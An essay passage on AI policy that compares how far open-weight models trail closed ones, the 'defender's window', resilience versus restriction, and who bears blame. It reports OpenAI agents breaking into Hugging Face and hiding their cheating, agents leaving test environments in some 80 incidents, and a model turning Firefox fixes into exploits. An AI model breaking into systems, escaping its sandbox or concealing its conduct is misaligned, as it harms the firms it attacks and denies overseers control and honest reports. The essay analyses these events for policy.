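Even a restriction that eventually fails can be useful if people repair their systems in the meantime. Open-weight models give a rough idea of how long they would have. The developers of such a model publish the numbers that make it work, so anyone can download, run and alter it. Once people have copies, nobody can withdraw it the way a company can stop offering a closed model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the hacking and risky biology tasks in one evaluation.

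Several groups have estimated how far open-weight models trail closed ones. AISI measured hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The research group Epoch AI has studied both hacking, in *Open-weight models*, and general ability, using its own index of model scores. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the best open-weight model and looked for the day a publicly available closed model first reached its score.

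| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking, most of 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | Hacking, 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, from January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | General ability, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

Open-weight models are a few months behind on every measure, but the gap isn't clearly shrinking. Epoch AI's October figure for hacking overlaps with the gap AISI found in 2025. By Raschka's method, Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind when it was released in 2024.

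These figures probably understate how much time defenders could have, because laboratories often have stronger private models. If a company lets only defenders use a model for two months before releasing it, and open-weight models match it four months after that, defenders get six months. But American rules alone would not apply to the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is Chinese. The best American one was 177 days behind, so even if every foreign open-weight model disappeared, Raschka's lag would grow only from about three months to about six.

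How much it helps to restrict a dangerous tool depends on how quickly vulnerable systems are repaired. Suppose that hospitals replace vulnerable computers at a steady pace over three years, and that criminals get a new hacking tool on the day the work starts. The average hospital would be exposed for 18 months. Keeping the tool from criminals for the first six months would reduce average exposure by 31%, to 12.5 months. A three-month delay would reduce it by 16%.

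If hospitals could finish the work in one year, the same six-month delay would cut their average exposure from 6 months to 1.5, or by 75%. But if they did nothing until the attacks began, the delay would not reduce their exposure. In this case, restriction and repair make each other more valuable, and a government that pays for only one wastes part of its money.

OpenAI makes a similar argument in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. It calls the present a "defender's window", in which AI can help people fix software before attackers get equally good tools. In June 2026, cybersecurity agencies from five English-speaking countries warned organizations to prepare. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concludes from the warning that the agencies no longer think they can keep powerful hacking tools from malicious users.

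Repairing software can also temporarily help attackers. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update, so an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned such fixes into working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. Part of the remedy is therefore to shorten the time between publishing a fix and installing it.

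The lag also affects how long a pause in the most advanced research could work if only the United States adopted it. If American laboratories stopped, developers elsewhere might reach the same level within months, though they would probably progress more slowly without new American models to learn from. After that, the pause would work only if other countries joined it. Sanders and Casar therefore include international agreements in their proposal, but these usually take far longer than a few months to negotiate.

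### Speed, reach and the chance of being wrong

A company can restrain its own technology within days of deciding to. *Path to Astra*, from OpenAI, describes a two-week pause in some training after the Hugging Face break-in, and a longer pause for one large training run, which OpenAI restarted on 28 August. Passing a law takes longer, and repairing a country's hospitals or courts may take decades. But some measures to make society less fragile are also quick. A power company can disconnect its control room from the internet within a week, while a worldwide ban on superintelligence could take years.

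When only some people take part, society-side measures work better than limits on building AI. A hospital that keeps offline copies of its records protects its own patients whatever other hospitals do, but a laboratory that declines to build a dangerous system protects hardly anyone if a rival builds it the following month. Similarly, Kapoor and Narayanan call controls on the spread of AI "brittle" because they depend on a single chokepoint. They worry that one discovery that made training much cheaper could suddenly break these controls, leaving a society that had relied on them with no other preparations.

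When nobody knows how dangerous a model is, there is reason to wait before publishing its weights, because a company can easily end a pause but can't easily withdraw the weights. Government powers can be harder to give up, though. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that emergency controls on AI would become permanent, because each new technology would bring a new reason for them. Their own example is more encouraging, since courts and later administrations eventually lifted American restrictions on encryption software.

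Resilience is useful even if the fears about AI are wrong, because hospitals face human hackers and power cuts anyway, whereas restrictions can do harm in that case. Bernardi and colleagues note that removing a model's knowledge of viruses might stop a terrorist but would also hinder students and medical researchers. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in their original essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, that if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse.

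Improving resilience can also fail, as the two imaginary worlds show. Suppose the same budget would remove 10% of either effect. Restraining the technology averts 2.5 points in both worlds, while repair averts 2.7 points in World A and 0.5 in World B. A government that put the chance of World B above about 9% would do better on average by restraining the technology. But if repair were four times as effective for the money, as in the last two rows of the earlier table, the government should choose repair unless it put the chance of World B above about 94%. For many decisions, finding out what a measure costs and achieves may be more useful than settling which world we live in.

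These calculations count the catastrophes averted but not the benefits of AI that a restriction would prevent. Alignment work and close monitoring sacrifice few of those benefits, since customers also want systems that do what they ask. Both are therefore good candidates for early spending even if the takeover argument is probably wrong. A permanent ban sacrifices much more, so the case for it depends more on that argument being right. The case for the cheapest repairs, such as offline backups, hardly depends on it.

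### Blame and remedy

Some critics suspect that people who call AI an amplifier are excusing its developers. If society was already fragile, a company could blame, for example, a hospital that hadn't updated its software. The law generally doesn't accept a victim's fragility as an excuse. Under the eggshell-skull rule in English and American law, someone who wrongly hits a person with an unusually thin skull has to pay for the whole injury, even if most people would have had only a bruise. The rule applies only to people who have done something wrong.

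The charge partly applies to Kapoor and Narayanan. They object to restricting AI companies partly because the burden falls on firms that are not directly responsible for the harm. That objection is reasonable when a criminal chooses to misuse a general-purpose tool, but it is much less convincing for the Hugging Face break-in, which happened after they wrote. Axios reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents took part and that they tried to hide their cheating. No outside criminal had asked them to do this. By November, California was suing OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents had left their test environments.

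Still, Kapoor and Narayanan also want developers to meet transparency and auditing requirements. In its plan for the defender's window, OpenAI asks governments to deal with insecure software and underfunded maintenance. This focus serves OpenAI's interests, since its own agents had just broken into another firm, but the company also asks for legal duties on developers. Pointing to existing weaknesses therefore does not necessarily mean wanting to excuse AI companies from responsibility.

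The opposite charge is that calling AI the cause excuses governments. Kapoor and Narayanan say restrictions are tempting because it is "morally satisfying" to put the burden on the companies that create the risk. A politician can win praise for punishing an AI laboratory while the local hospital keeps using obsolete computers. The official summary of the Sanders and Casar bill gives the charge some support, because it contains nothing about strengthening hospitals, power grids or elections. But one bill does not have to cover everything, and a government can hold companies to strict rules while also paying to strengthen these systems.

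Whoever is to blame for a problem doesn't have to be the one who fixes it, although both charges assume otherwise. If a factory poisons a river and the cheapest way to protect the town is a filter at the town's waterworks, the town can install the filter and bill the factory. Similarly, a government could tax AI developers to pay for new hospital computers, even if the hospitals are the better place to act. It could also, without blaming a careful developer for anything, require it to add a safeguard that would be cheap for the developer and expensive for everyone else.

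Bernardi and colleagues note that penalties, although imposed after a harm, work mainly by deterring it. A developer that expects to pay for its agents' break-ins has a reason to contain those agents. Penalties work well for harms that a company can afford to pay for. But a catastrophe could cost more than any company owns, and after the worst kind there would be no courts to collect the money. For those risks, the rules have to apply before anyone builds the system.
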